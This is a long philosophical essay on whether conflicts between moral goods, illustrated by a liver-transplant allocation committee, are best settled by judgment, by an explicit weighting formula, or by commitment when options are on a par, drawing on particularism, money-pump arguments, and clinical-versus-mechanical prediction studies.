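The most extreme version of particularism holds that there are no true moral principles. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Richard Holton defends a milder one. He accepts that every correct moral verdict follows from some true principles together with the facts, but denies that any finite set of principles yields all the correct verdicts. He compares ethics with arithmetic, which people do not consider arbitrary even though Kurt Gödel's work shows that no finite set of axioms yields all its truths. Dancy's later version allows that some principles may be true but holds that moral thought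 and judgment do not depend on them. David McNaughton, who calls principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", defends a fourth, practical version, on which people should not let principles guide them.

Someone who thinks that only judgment can settle conflicts between goods must accept Holton's claim, at least for those conflicts, that there are correct verdicts and no finite set of rules yields them all. She does not need the extreme version, because she can agree with Ross that saving lives always counts in favour of a policy.

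Dancy's claim about dependence is too weak to establish the particularist's view. Fluent speakers can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules. Similarly, a complete formula for trading lives against fairness might exist even though wise people manage without it. McNaughton's advice would not establish the view either. It could be good even if a complete set of principles existed, because people might apply them badly.

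Selim Berker has raised a difficulty for philosophers who accept holism and deny that any finite formula turns reasons into verdicts. In a weighted sum, a feature counts in favour of an option by raising the option's total. Berker argues that without such a formula, "counting in favour" is a metaphor that particularists cannot explain. Ross has at least a partial answer. If policy A+ saves five more lives than A and is otherwise the same, then A+ is better, which gives some meaning to the claim that lives count without requiring a formula for ranking A+ against B. Dancy can use comparisons like this too, but only one case at a time, since he denies that the same improvement must count in the same way elsewhere.

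### Principles that explain and principles that guide

McKeever and Ridge call a principle a standard if it explains what makes acts right or wrong, and a guide if it helps people to act well. "Buy low and sell high" describes what success in the stock market consists in, but it is little use to someone deciding what to buy this morning. "Have a diversified portfolio" is better advice, although diversification is not what success consists in. Many utilitarians treat their own theory as a standard rather than a guide. They think that acts are right because they maximize happiness, but that people who tried to calculate the consequences of everything they did would often get it wrong and would do better to follow ordinary rules about lying and promises.

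A true standard could have so many exceptions that nobody could use it. Väyrynen points out that a rule too simple to be true can still be valuable because it oversimplifies in a useful way. "Killing is wrong" makes no exception for justified killings, but it still serves most people well. A guide also doesn't have to work mechanically. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park, and somebody has to judge whether it applies to a jeep displayed there as a war memorial.

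The designer of a score for ranking liver patients can therefore defend it as a guide without claiming that urgency minus λ times distance is what makes an allocation right. Arguing that no finite standard exists would not refute this defense. A particularist would have to show that people who use the score choose worse than people who don't.

Particularists worry that people who rely on principles attend to the features those principles mention and miss others, and that a person of principle may refuse to make an obviously right decision because she cannot square it with an earlier one. Generalists worry more about special pleading, in which people sincerely persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. Someone who commits to a principle before her interests are at stake will find this harder to do. Dancy replies that the only real remedy is to look again, as hard as one can,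 at the reasons in the case. He admits that this can fail, but says that principles can too. His remedy seems weak against special pleading, because the person who looks again has the same interests as before. Hooker adds that people who follow principles are easier to predict.

### Rules that list their own exceptions

McKeever and Ridge argue that holism, even if true, does not support particularism, because a principle can mention the context on which a reason depends. Holton illustrates the point with a compost heap full of worms, which thrive only at a certain level of acidity. The alkalinity of a material is a reason to add it to a heap that is too acidic and a reason not to add it to one that is already too alkaline, so composting is holistic in Dancy's sense. A gardener can still work out the ideal conditions for worms and derive rules from them, as long as the rules refer to both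 the material and the state of the heap.

A moral principle of this kind, adapted from one Väyrynen discusses, might read: "If someone has promised to do something, that is a reason for her to do it, unless another person deceived or forced her into promising, the promised act is itself wrong, or the person she promised has released her." Promises are holistic reasons here, since a promise made at gunpoint is no reason at all. But if the list of conditions is complete, the principle has no exceptions. The committee could similarly adopt the rule that a regional gap in access counts against a policy unless the policy leaves patients in every region better off than the alternative would.

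The promise principle is less of a formula than it looks. Applying it requires knowing whether the promised act is wrong, which takes moral judgment or further principles. It is also only a contributory principle, so it gives the man on his way to lunch a reason to keep his promise but doesn't settle whether he should stop for the injured person. McKeever and Ridge's reply therefore answers Dancy's argument against contributory principles but does not yet answer Ross, who accepted such principles and still saw no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

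Dancy replies that a generalist who keeps adding conditions ends up with something other than a reason. The fact that a promise was made without threats, for example, is not a reason to keep it, but only allows the promise to be one. The full set of conditions therefore guarantees that there is a reason somewhere among them. He may be right about reasons, but someone drafting a rule would want such a guarantee. Dancy also says that if reasons are holistic and still fit a set of principles, the fit is a "cosmic accident". But the rules for compost are not accidental, because they follow from what worms need. Moral principles could have a similar explanation, and whether they do depends on what makes things good or right, which holism does not settle.

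Schroeder thinks holism is so obviously compatible with exceptionless generalizations that Dancy must have something else in mind. He suggests that Dancy's real target is the idea that every reason derives from a few features that are reasons in their own right, whatever the circumstances. Many philosophers hold this idea, and rejecting it would be significant. But someone could reject it and still accept a complete and general account of when each feature counts. The logician John Horty has built a model that gives such an account. It treats reasons as defaults, such as the assumption that a bird can fly, which someone drops on learning that the bird is a penguin. Schroeder reports that the model accommodates Dancy's enablers, defeaters, intensifiers and attenuators, and uses general principles to predict how they work. In a later paper, *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010), he complains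 that particularists emphasise holism but have not been able to explain it.

A better argument for particularism is that the exceptions never end. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who are generalists, describe in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) how easily verdicts reverse. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly, change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and return to the first verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a similar series. A rule against killing needs an exception for self-defence, which needs its own exception for people who overreact. Holton concludes that the case for particularism requires both holism and infinitely many relevant considerations.

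McKeever and Ridge answer that the list must be finite, because practical wisdom would otherwise be impossible. A wise person can judge correctly in unfamiliar circumstances if she knows the facts. To do so, she has to check which features are reasons and whether anything defeats them. Her mind is limited, so she could not finish if the possible reasons and defeaters were endless.

Schroeder doubts that particularists must believe in anyone so reliable, since a person can know some moral truths without being able to judge correctly in every circumstance. He also points out that almost anything can be evidence for a belief or undermine such evidence, as the drug undermines the evidence of red-looking objects. McKeever and Ridge accept this about evidence, yet people still know a great deal without checking every possibility. Perhaps a wise person likewise notices defeaters when they arise,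 without having a list of them.

Holton's own proposal does not require a complete list. He reads "lying is wrong" as the claim that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Once someone has reached a verdict, she can use such principles to justify it to others. They are much less useful for finding the verdict, because she has no way to know in advance which principles might supersede the one she started with. A committee member could justify a vote for policy B this way, but she would first have to decide that fairness takes priority.

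### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith offer a more ambitious argument for generalism, meant to show that right acts follow a pattern whether or not anyone has described it. They start from the widely shared view that if two acts and their entire surroundings are alike in every non-moral respect, both acts are right or neither is. So one could in principle list a complete description of every possible right act, and any act fitting one of these descriptions would be right.

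Such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would be endless and full of irrelevant detail, and particularists can accept that it exists. But people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They cannot have memorised an endless list, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that they must have picked up something that right acts have in common. A statement linking this common element to rightness would be a moral principle.

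The common element need not be a single property. Wittgenstein observed that games resemble one another in overlapping ways without sharing any one feature. Jackson and his co-authors reply that all games might still have at least one feature from some limited set, and that someone who learns the word "game" has picked up this more complicated pattern.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and Predication Supervenience*, defends particularism by describing ways people could learn a concept without learning a property that all its instances share. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn what typical birds are like, rather than a property common to all birds. They might learn about right acts in the same way. Another possible explanation is McDowell's shared sense of similarity, which Tsu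 traces to a shared way of life. Tsu also mentions the word "jade", which people use consistently even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition.

Dancy likewise compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". Usually "and" joins two claims, but competent speakers also understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without relating them to a core meaning. They know a range of contributions the word can make. An experienced member of the transplant committee would similarly know various ways a gap in access can matter. Having seen it matter in one case, she knows it might matter in the next and checks whether it does.

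These replies show that people could learn moral words without finding one property that all right acts share. They are weaker evidence that no rule could capture what people have learned. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a good rule for identifying jade, although Tsu regards such lists as too trivial to count as a shared pattern. Rosch's account might also lead to a formula that counts how many typical features something has and requires enough of them. The formula could be too complicated for anyone to write out, like the patterns that artificial neural networks learn from examples.

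Tsu makes a stronger point by distinguishing a pattern that exists from one that someone can state. Nobody has convincingly stated what all games have in common, let alone all right acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that people grasp the pattern without being able to state it, but Tsu replies that they must then explain how people learn something so complex. Even if they could, their argument would establish only a standard for right action, without giving anyone a guide to it.

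The argument is also weakest where goods conflict. It infers a pattern from people's competence, and competence is easiest to recognise where people agree, as they do in condemning a cold-blooded murder. If experienced committee members still disagree about policies A and B after a full discussion, their votes are little evidence that they have all learned the same pattern. There may be a correct answer that some of them see, but their shared ability to use the word "right" does not show that there is one.

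Particularists have therefore not proved that a complete moral theory is impossible, and a defender of formulas can reasonably keep looking for one. But it is hard to dispute their more modest claim that nobody now has a rule for conflicts between goods that is both complete and simple enough to use. The designer of the liver score has to choose λ before seeing the patients the score will rank, and she cannot consult a perfect standard even if one exists. She can list the exceptions she has thought of, but she still has to decide what should happen when a patient's case is not on the list.

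## The case for an explicit weighting rule

A designer who refuses to set a rate for trading urgency against distance still has to send each liver somewhere. Over time, her decisions will favour distant or nearby patients to some degree, which implies a rate that nobody has examined. Defenders of weighting rules think every choice between goods implies such a rate, and that people do better to state it openly.

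### The rate implied by a choice

Let k be the largest number of extra deaths that an authority will accept to narrow the regional access gap by one point. Policies A and B are equally good if k is 2.5, so preferring A implies a k below 2.5, and preferring B implies a k above it. Further decisions narrow the range. If the authority that preferred A also favors a measure that causes 10 extra deaths and narrows the gap by 5 points, its k must be above 2. After enough decisions, an observer could either estimate k fairly closely or find that no single value fits them all.

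Suppose that no single value fits all the authority's decisions. In one it accepts 4 deaths to narrow the gap by a point, and in another it refuses to accept 1 death for a point. Reversing the first decision would save 4 lives and widen the gap by a point, while reversing the second would cause 1 more death and narrow the gap by a point. If the authority reversed both, the gap would stay the same and 3 more people would survive. This is an improvement however much fairness is worth, so someone who would accept 10 deaths for a point and someone who would accept none should both welcome it.

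The argument assumes that each point of the gap matters equally wherever it occurs, which particularists deny. Perhaps the first decision narrowed a gap that officials had created by favouring hospitals in the capital, while the second concerned mountain patients who live far from any hospital. The swap would then restore the favouritism and offset it with better access in the mountains. The statistic would not change, but a particularist could reasonably deny that the result was equally fair.

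A defender of rules can accept this example and give the two kinds of gap different rates. She will still insist that the authority identify some relevant difference between the cases, because otherwise three people die and nobody gains anything. That demand is fair, but it is much weaker than a demand for a fixed k, because McDowell's virtuous person could meet it by describing what she saw in each case.

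The swap shows that even someone who believes many trade-offs have no right answer has a reason to make her decisions consistent. Suppose that any rate from 1 to 4 deaths a point is defensible. Each of the authority's decisions is then defensible by itself, but together they waste three lives.

A single choice may not reveal a rate at all. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions a common defence of the completeness assumption, that "people, in the end, make choices". But people can choose without having ranked the options, for instance by drawing lots. Wang points out that the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose, assumes completeness and so excludes incomparable options. If the committee member votes for A, her colleagues can infer that she did not think A was worse, but not that her k is below 2.5.

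### Lives lost through inconsistent spending

In the 1990s the risk analysts Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to estimate how many lives the United States loses through inconsistent decisions. They and their colleagues at Harvard first collected published figures on 587 ways of preventing early deaths, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) reports that the median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

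In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and Graham took the 185 measures that had national data and asked experts how widely each was used. Tengs later summarised the results in a report for the NCPA, a policy institute. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life, a difference of about 60,000 lives a year.

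One of Tengs's examples closely resembles the swap. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of the newborns went unscreened. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from the controls to screening would save 192 more years of life annually, with a negligible effect on the plant workers.

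This comparison does not require a price for a year of life. A price is needed only to decide how much to spend in total, and even then a rough one may be enough. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 life-saving programmes and found that, within a broad range, the value assigned to preventing a death usually made no difference to which programmes were worthwhile. An example from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to value a life* helps explain why. Economists estimate what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and one such estimate implies $12 million for each death prevented. A regulation that costs $400 million a year and prevents 200 deaths costs $2 million per death, so it would pass even if the estimate were several times too high. At $4 billion a year, it would cost $20 million per death and fail.

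The figure of 60,000 lives became famous, and Graham called the deaths that better spending could have prevented "statistical murder." *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002) disputes the figure. Heinzerling, a law professor, opposed Graham's appointment to head the White House office that reviews federal regulations. She found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study had never taken effect. Tengs said the study assumed that only 20 of its 185 measures were not in use at all, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as partly or fully in use. Governments could not redirect money from measures on which nobody was spending it. The study also listed some measures more than once, including the controls at phosphorus plants, which it listed five times.

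Critics also fault Tengs and Graham for ignoring nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, which many environmental rules exist to prevent. Tengs and Graham also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. Cancers caused by pollution usually take decades to develop, so discounting makes pollution controls look worse than most medical care.

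These criticisms make the total unreliable. They do less to explain away the largest disparities, since the emission controls cost more than 20,000 times as much per year of life as the screening. But interchangeability is easiest to accept in a case like this, where both programmes exist mainly to prevent early deaths. The study is good evidence that unplanned spending wastes lives, but weak evidence for an exchange rate between lives and clean rivers. Heinzerling's complaint about the omitted benefits also points to the risk that any formula will give an unmeasured good a weight of zero, even if nobody decided that it was worthless.

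Graham continued to defend the approach after leaving government. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2020), he draws on his time in the White House office to argue that weighing costs against benefits has protected valuable life-saving regulations, despite its reputation for favouring deregulation.

### What follows from consistent preferences

Decision theorists offer a more abstract argument for formulas, based on representation theorems. These show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximizing some function.

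If a person's preferences among options with certain results satisfy three axioms, there is a function u that assigns a higher number to whichever option she prefers. Completeness requires that, of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity requires, roughly, that tiny changes in the options never suddenly reverse a preference. If the number of options is finite, continuity is unnecessary, since someone could list the options from worst to best and number the list.

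Policies usually have uncertain results, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem for these cases. It treats options as lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and needs a different form of continuity. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble that almost certainly yields X but could yield Z must be better than Y, and some gamble that almost certainly yields Z but could yield X must be worse than Y. A fourth axiom, independence, requires that a preference for X over Y survive when each is combined with the same chance of some third result. As *There are no coherence theorems* states the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she maximizes the expected value of some function. The expected value is the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a policy with an even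 chance of scoring 10 or 4 has an expected value of 7.

A weighted sum with fixed weights assumes that the exchange rate between deaths and the access gap stays the same however large the gap is, and these theorems do not imply that. Suppose an authority scores each policy by adding the number of deaths to a tenth of the square of the access gap, and prefers lower scores. Policy A scores 1,000 + 90 = 1,090 and policy B scores 1,050 + 10 = 1,060, so it prefers B. When the gap is 30 points, it will accept about 6 more deaths to narrow the gap by one point, but when the gap is 10 points it will accept only about 2. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, but no single k describes them.

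The committee member's preferences violate completeness, since she prefers neither A nor B and is not indifferent between them. The theorems do not apply to her, so they give her no reason to change. Someone who wants to use them against her has to show that rationality requires completeness, which even decision theorists dispute. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

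### Money pumps

The best-known attempt to show that reason requires completeness is the money-pump argument, which aims to prove that people who violate an axiom will knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) introduces the idea with an academic whose preferences run in a circle. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean who knows this charges him $20 for each of three exchanges, which leave him in his original post and $60 poorer.

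Incomplete preferences seem to allow a similar loss. Suppose policy A+, the slight improvement on A, is in force. The committee member can replace it with B, and she knows she will then be able to replace B with A. She does not think B is worse than A+, or A worse than B, so she may make both changes. If she does, she ends up with A, which has the same gap as A+ but five more deaths a year.

Her preferences don't force her to make both changes, though, and Gustafsson agrees that a good pump should leave its victim no choice. He therefore constructs one with more steps. In the version below, A+ remains in force unless the member accepts one of four offers. They come in order, and the process ends once she accepts one.

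| Offer | Policy she gets by accepting | Deaths a year | Regional access gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 2 | A− | 1,005 | 30 points |
| 3 | B | 1,050 | 10 points |
| 4 | B− | 1,055 | 10 points |

Suppose she can rank policies only when they have the same gap, and she knows all the offers in advance and works backwards. At the fourth offer, she could reasonably choose either B− or A+. So if she refuses B at the third offer, she might end up with B−, which is worse than B, and she cannot end up with anything better than B. The cautious choice is to accept B. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between A− and B, and could reasonably take either. So refusing A at the first offer might leave her with A−, which is worse than A, and cannot leave her with anything better than A. The cautious choice is to accept A. She then has a policy with five more deaths a year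 than A+, which she could have kept by refusing every offer.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility, describes a simple policy that lets the member escape. She never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the two-step case, once she has given up A+ for B, she will not accept A, which is consistent with her preferences because she does not think A is better than B. In the longer case, she knows she will not take A− after refusing A, or B− after refusing B. She can safely refuse the first offer because she will end up with A+ or B, and neither is worse than A.

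The essay also argues that someone who has transitive strict preferences and knows the offers in advance can always follow this policy without acting against her preferences. She moves on to a later choice only if it includes an option no worse than any she is passing up, which the policy then allows her to choose.

Gustafsson objects that the policy gives weight to a sunk cost. When the member compares B with A, she can no longer have A+, and he thinks only the remaining options should matter. It does look odd that, under her policy, two people with the same values could face the same choice between B and A, yet only the one who had once turned down A+ would have to refuse A.

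But ignoring sunk costs is normally good advice because it prevents waste, and here it would allow waste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Broome's similar view that someone who chooses a legal career over a musical one has also decided against any less successful musical career. She can change her mind later if she repudiates her first decision. A committee that keeps minutes could follow the same principle. The money pump is a good reason for the committee to remember what it has rejected, but a much weaker reason to rank every pair of policies.

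Gustafsson argues more persuasively that a person can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options in advance. It is enough to have a procedure, such as a weighting rule, for comparing any two options when they arise. A calculator can likewise add any two numbers because it stores a short procedure for addition, not the sum of every pair.

### Incomparability under uncertainty

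*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives a newer argument for completeness that does not depend on any series of trades. It supposes that a certain artist's life and a certain banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. Two people's lives depend on a fair coin. In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, with the roles depending on the toss. In the second, both have the slightly better artist's life if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails.

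The second lottery seems better for each person, and therefore better overall, because both lotteries give her an even chance of the banker's life and the second gives her a better artist's life. But if the lives are incomparable, neither two slightly improved artists nor two bankers are better than one artist and one banker. No possible outcome of the second lottery is then better than any possible outcome of the first, which suggests that the second lottery is not better overall. These conclusions contradict each other, so one of the assumptions must be false, and Tarsney and colleagues argue that it may be incomparability.

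They also say which assumption a believer in incomparability should give up instead, namely that a lottery can be better only if one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. Someone who thinks of incomparability as a difference among several acceptable rankings can easily give this up. Let the artist's life be worth x, the banker's life y, and the small improvement d. Some acceptable rankings make x larger and others make y larger. The first lottery yields a total of x + y however the coin lands. The second yields either 2x + 2d or 2y, which averages x + y + d. The second lottery is therefore better by d on every acceptable ranking, even though the rankings differ on how its outcomes compare with those of the first. This reply is convincing, and the argument does not seem to force anyone who can give it to accept completeness.

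The same idea suggests a weighting rule that the committee member could accept. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* describes a long tradition of representing incomplete preferences with a set of functions instead of one. The committee could adopt every rate from 1 to 4 deaths a point and call one policy better than another only if it is better at every rate. A is better than B at 1 death a point but worse at 4, so the rule does not rank them. It does not rank A+ and B either, because they are equal at 2.75, which is within the range. But it ranks A+ above A, because A+ is better at every rate. The rule reproduces the pattern that no single rate could, and it still rejects any measure that causes 5 deaths for each point gained.

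The small-improvement test therefore counts against rules that rank every pair of options, but not against explicit rules in general. But someone has to defend 1 and 4 as the limits of the range, and it is hard to believe that 4 deaths a point is defensible while 4.01 is not. The rule also leaves the committee to choose between A and B by some other means.

### A function that fits any choices

Even when a judge's preferences are complete and consistent, the theorems say little about how she reaches them. Any fixed pattern of choice maximizes some function. Suppose that in every possible situation s there is exactly one option that a certain judge would choose. Define

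u(x, s) = 1 if she would choose option x in situation s, and u(x, s) = 0 otherwise.

The judge always chooses the option with the highest value of the function u. The same construction works for Aristotle's wise person, for someone who always picks the first option on the list, and for someone who prefers A to B on weekdays and B to A at weekends. The function is useless as advice, because we can calculate its value only by finding out what the judge would choose.

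A defender of formulas will reply that the theorems concern preferences between outcomes, and that this function illegitimately counts the same outcome as different in different situations. Gustafsson recognises the problem. If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any sequence of choices satisfies the axioms, because "policy A on a weekday" and "policy A at the weekend", for example, count as different outcomes. He proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if someone may rationally care about the difference.

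This rules out the weekend preference, but someone still has to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about. Particularists and their opponents disagree about whether a point of the access gap in the capital is the same outcome as a point in the mountains. The axioms cannot settle that question because it must be answered before anyone can apply them.

Even a legitimate function may only describe choices without guiding them. In the theorems, the numbers record a ranking that already exists. If the committee member cannot decide between A and B, she cannot look up the values of u, because they depend on her decision. A weighting rule is useful only if it is short enough to write down and gives verdicts on cases that the people who wrote it have not already decided. Tests are needed to show that such rules can match or outperform experienced people.

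### Judges against formulas

Psychologists have run many tests in which they give experts and a formula the same information about a group of people, then compare the predictions of each with what happened. Grove and Meehl (1996) define the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, people combine the information by thinking about it informally and sometimes discussing it, as doctors do in case conferences. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. A transplant committee that debates each case uses the clinical method.

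The psychologist Paul Meehl began the debate in 1954 with the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally good in many of the studies, so the usual advantage of a formula is modest. But a formula seldom does much worse than an expert, and it is usually cheaper.

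Even crude formulas perform well. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which 80 graduate students used ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings, to predict the grades of 90 others, who were studying psychology at the University of Illinois. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave all ten measures equal weight achieved 0.60.

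Dawes also reports that researchers built a formula to imitate each of these judges, using the weight that person's predictions gave to each measure. The formulas achieved 0.50 on average, predicting grades better than the people they imitated. This is probably because people apply their own standards unevenly. They get tired, or the previous case influences them, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same information.

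People have to choose the measures and know whether each counts for or against success, and Dawes thinks experts are good at this. They are much worse at combining the measures into an overall verdict. If the same holds for moral choices, the ability that Aristotle and Nussbaum describe would be valuable for noticing what matters in a situation and less reliable for weighing it. The designer of an organ allocation score could then ask experienced doctors which attributes to include and leave the addition to a computer.

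Meehl anticipated the particularist's objection that formulas miss exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, 1989) reports that experts who are free to overrule formulas find too many exceptions, and that their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. Particularists are right that exceptions exist, but recognising them reliably is a separate skill, and experts have less of it than they believe.

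In all these tasks, everyone agreed on the outcome to use as the standard, such as students' grades or patients' recovery. No later event will show whether policy B was worth 50 additional deaths. The studies therefore give the transplant committee a strong reason to use formulas to forecast how many people would die under each policy, but they do not directly test any method of weighing those deaths against fairness. A formula that imitated the member's past votes would remove the fluctuations in her judgment, some of which might have reflected sensitivity to features the formula left out.

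### Inconsistency without a right answer

Inconsistency is a fault that researchers can measure without knowing the right answer, by checking whether different people give the same verdict on the same case. Criminal sentencing is a useful example because a judge has to weigh punishment, public safety and mercy, and no later event shows what the sentence should have been. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, a study by Kevin Clancy and colleagues (1981), 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. They were unanimous on whether to imprison the offender in only three cases. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

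Some of this variation may reflect stable differences in how much each judge values mercy, but the length of an offender's sentence still depends on which judge hears the case. A second kind of test removes differences between people by giving one person the same case twice. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen asked experienced software developers to estimate how long various tasks would take, then gave them some of the tasks again weeks later. The two estimates differed by 71% on average.

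The transplant committee could test itself in the same way by slipping an old case, with the names changed, into a later meeting. A member who reversed her vote could not explain this as sensitivity to context, because every relevant feature would be the same. Even Nussbaum holds that people should act alike in identical circumstances. A member who regarded the two options as incomparable would have a better excuse, since she would consider either vote permissible, but patients could still complain that their treatment had depended on the date of the meeting.

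American sentencing also provides some evidence about what happens when a rule replaces judgment. From 1987, federal judges had to follow guidelines that set a range of prison terms based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges who received similar mixes of cases. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 4.9 months before the guidelines and about 3.9 months afterwards. Many judges complained that the guidelines kept them from considering an offender's circumstances. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

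The reduction in disparity between judges was real but fairly small, and it does not show that the sentences became more just. A law that imposed ten years for every offence would have eliminated the disparity completely.

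## Choosing when neither judgment nor formula finds an answer

Judges who give different sentences for the same crime may not all be making mistakes. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgment "noise" and compare it to shots scattered around a bullseye. Chang (2025) replies in *Aligning AI with Human Values* that some decisions about sentencing and foster care have several bullseyes. If so, some of the variation in the 208 federal judges' sentences may not have been error, and neither a wiser judge nor a better formula could have removed it by finding the correct sentence. Two offenders with the same record could still complain of unequal treatment, but neither could show that his own sentence was wrong.

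The third position on conflicts between goods is that in some cases the reasons favour neither option. Neither wise judgment nor a formula can then find an answer, but someone still has to choose. Philosophers who accept this disagree about why the reasons do not settle the choice and what the chooser can do next.

### Why some choices are hard

*Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) discusses choices in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that the difficulty of such choices need not come from ignorance, though many people would explain it that way. In Chang's example, someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but she still does not find it tastier than the sorbet, so by the small-improvement test the two were not equally tasty. Her own judgment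 settles what tastes better to her, so she cannot be missing a fact.

Most important choices are not like this, so Chang needs a further step to cover them. She argues that a chooser needs only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence to act on given the stakes. A commuter who is fairly sure he turned off the kitchen lights should not go back to check, but he should if he is only fairly sure that he did not leave his baby in a hot car. Chang thinks people can be practically certain that neither of two careers is better and that the two are not equally good.

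Extending the argument from desserts to careers is plausible, but extending it to public policy is harder to justify. Chang accepts that practical certainty requires more confidence when more is at stake, and here 50 deaths a year are at stake. The transplant committee member also has no special authority over how many lives fairness is worth, whereas she does over how sorbet tastes to her. Ignorance therefore remains a credible explanation for her hesitation between policies A and B.

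Chang also denies that hard choices involve incomparable options. She uses "incomparable" more narrowly than most philosophers, for options that stand in no comparative relation at all. She thinks rational choice between such options would be impossible, whereas people choose careers and places to live for reasons.

Suppose that a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts and that someone wants the pear. Raz thinks her desire is not a reason that bears on the comparison, but that it still makes choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison, and if it is not, bringing it in changes the question. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome defends choosing between such options more simply, observing that a person can choose rationally without believing that her choice is the better one. Buridan's ass, which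 starved because it could not choose between its options, was not being rational. Chang would answer that "not worse" is a verdict of reason only if some comparative relation holds between the options, but that is the point in dispute.

### A fourth relation

Chang's own explanation is parity, in which two options differ in value but the difference favours neither. People usually assume that a difference favouring neither option must be zero, as when two weights balance on a scale. Chang thinks this is true of quantities such as weight but not of values, which also differ in quality. Sorbet and pie please in very different ways, so the difference between them is not zero, even though it favours neither.

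| Relation | Favours one option? | Size of the difference | Chang's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Not zero | Choose the better option |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either, perhaps with a coin |
| On a par | No | Not zero | Commit to one or drift into one |
| Incomparable in Chang's sense | No difference to assess | None | Plump for one without the guidance of reason |

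Options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet, because the thimbleful is too small to be in the same neighbourhood. Two essays that both deserve a B may be on a par if one is original and the other thorough.

Parity fits the committee member's judgments, because policy A+ can be on a par with B, and B on a par with A, even though A+ is better than A. But her judgments would look the same if the policies were incomparable in Chang's narrower sense, so they cannot show which relation holds. In practice, Chang's claim about how to respond separates the two views.

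### Creating a reason by committing

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which do not depend on the chooser's will, from will-based reasons, which the chooser creates. Suppose careers in philosophy and law are on a par for someone. She can put herself behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, much as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause. The excitement then gives her an additional reason to choose philosophy, which may make it the better choice for her. Someone else in her position could commit to the financial security of law, and law might then be better for him.

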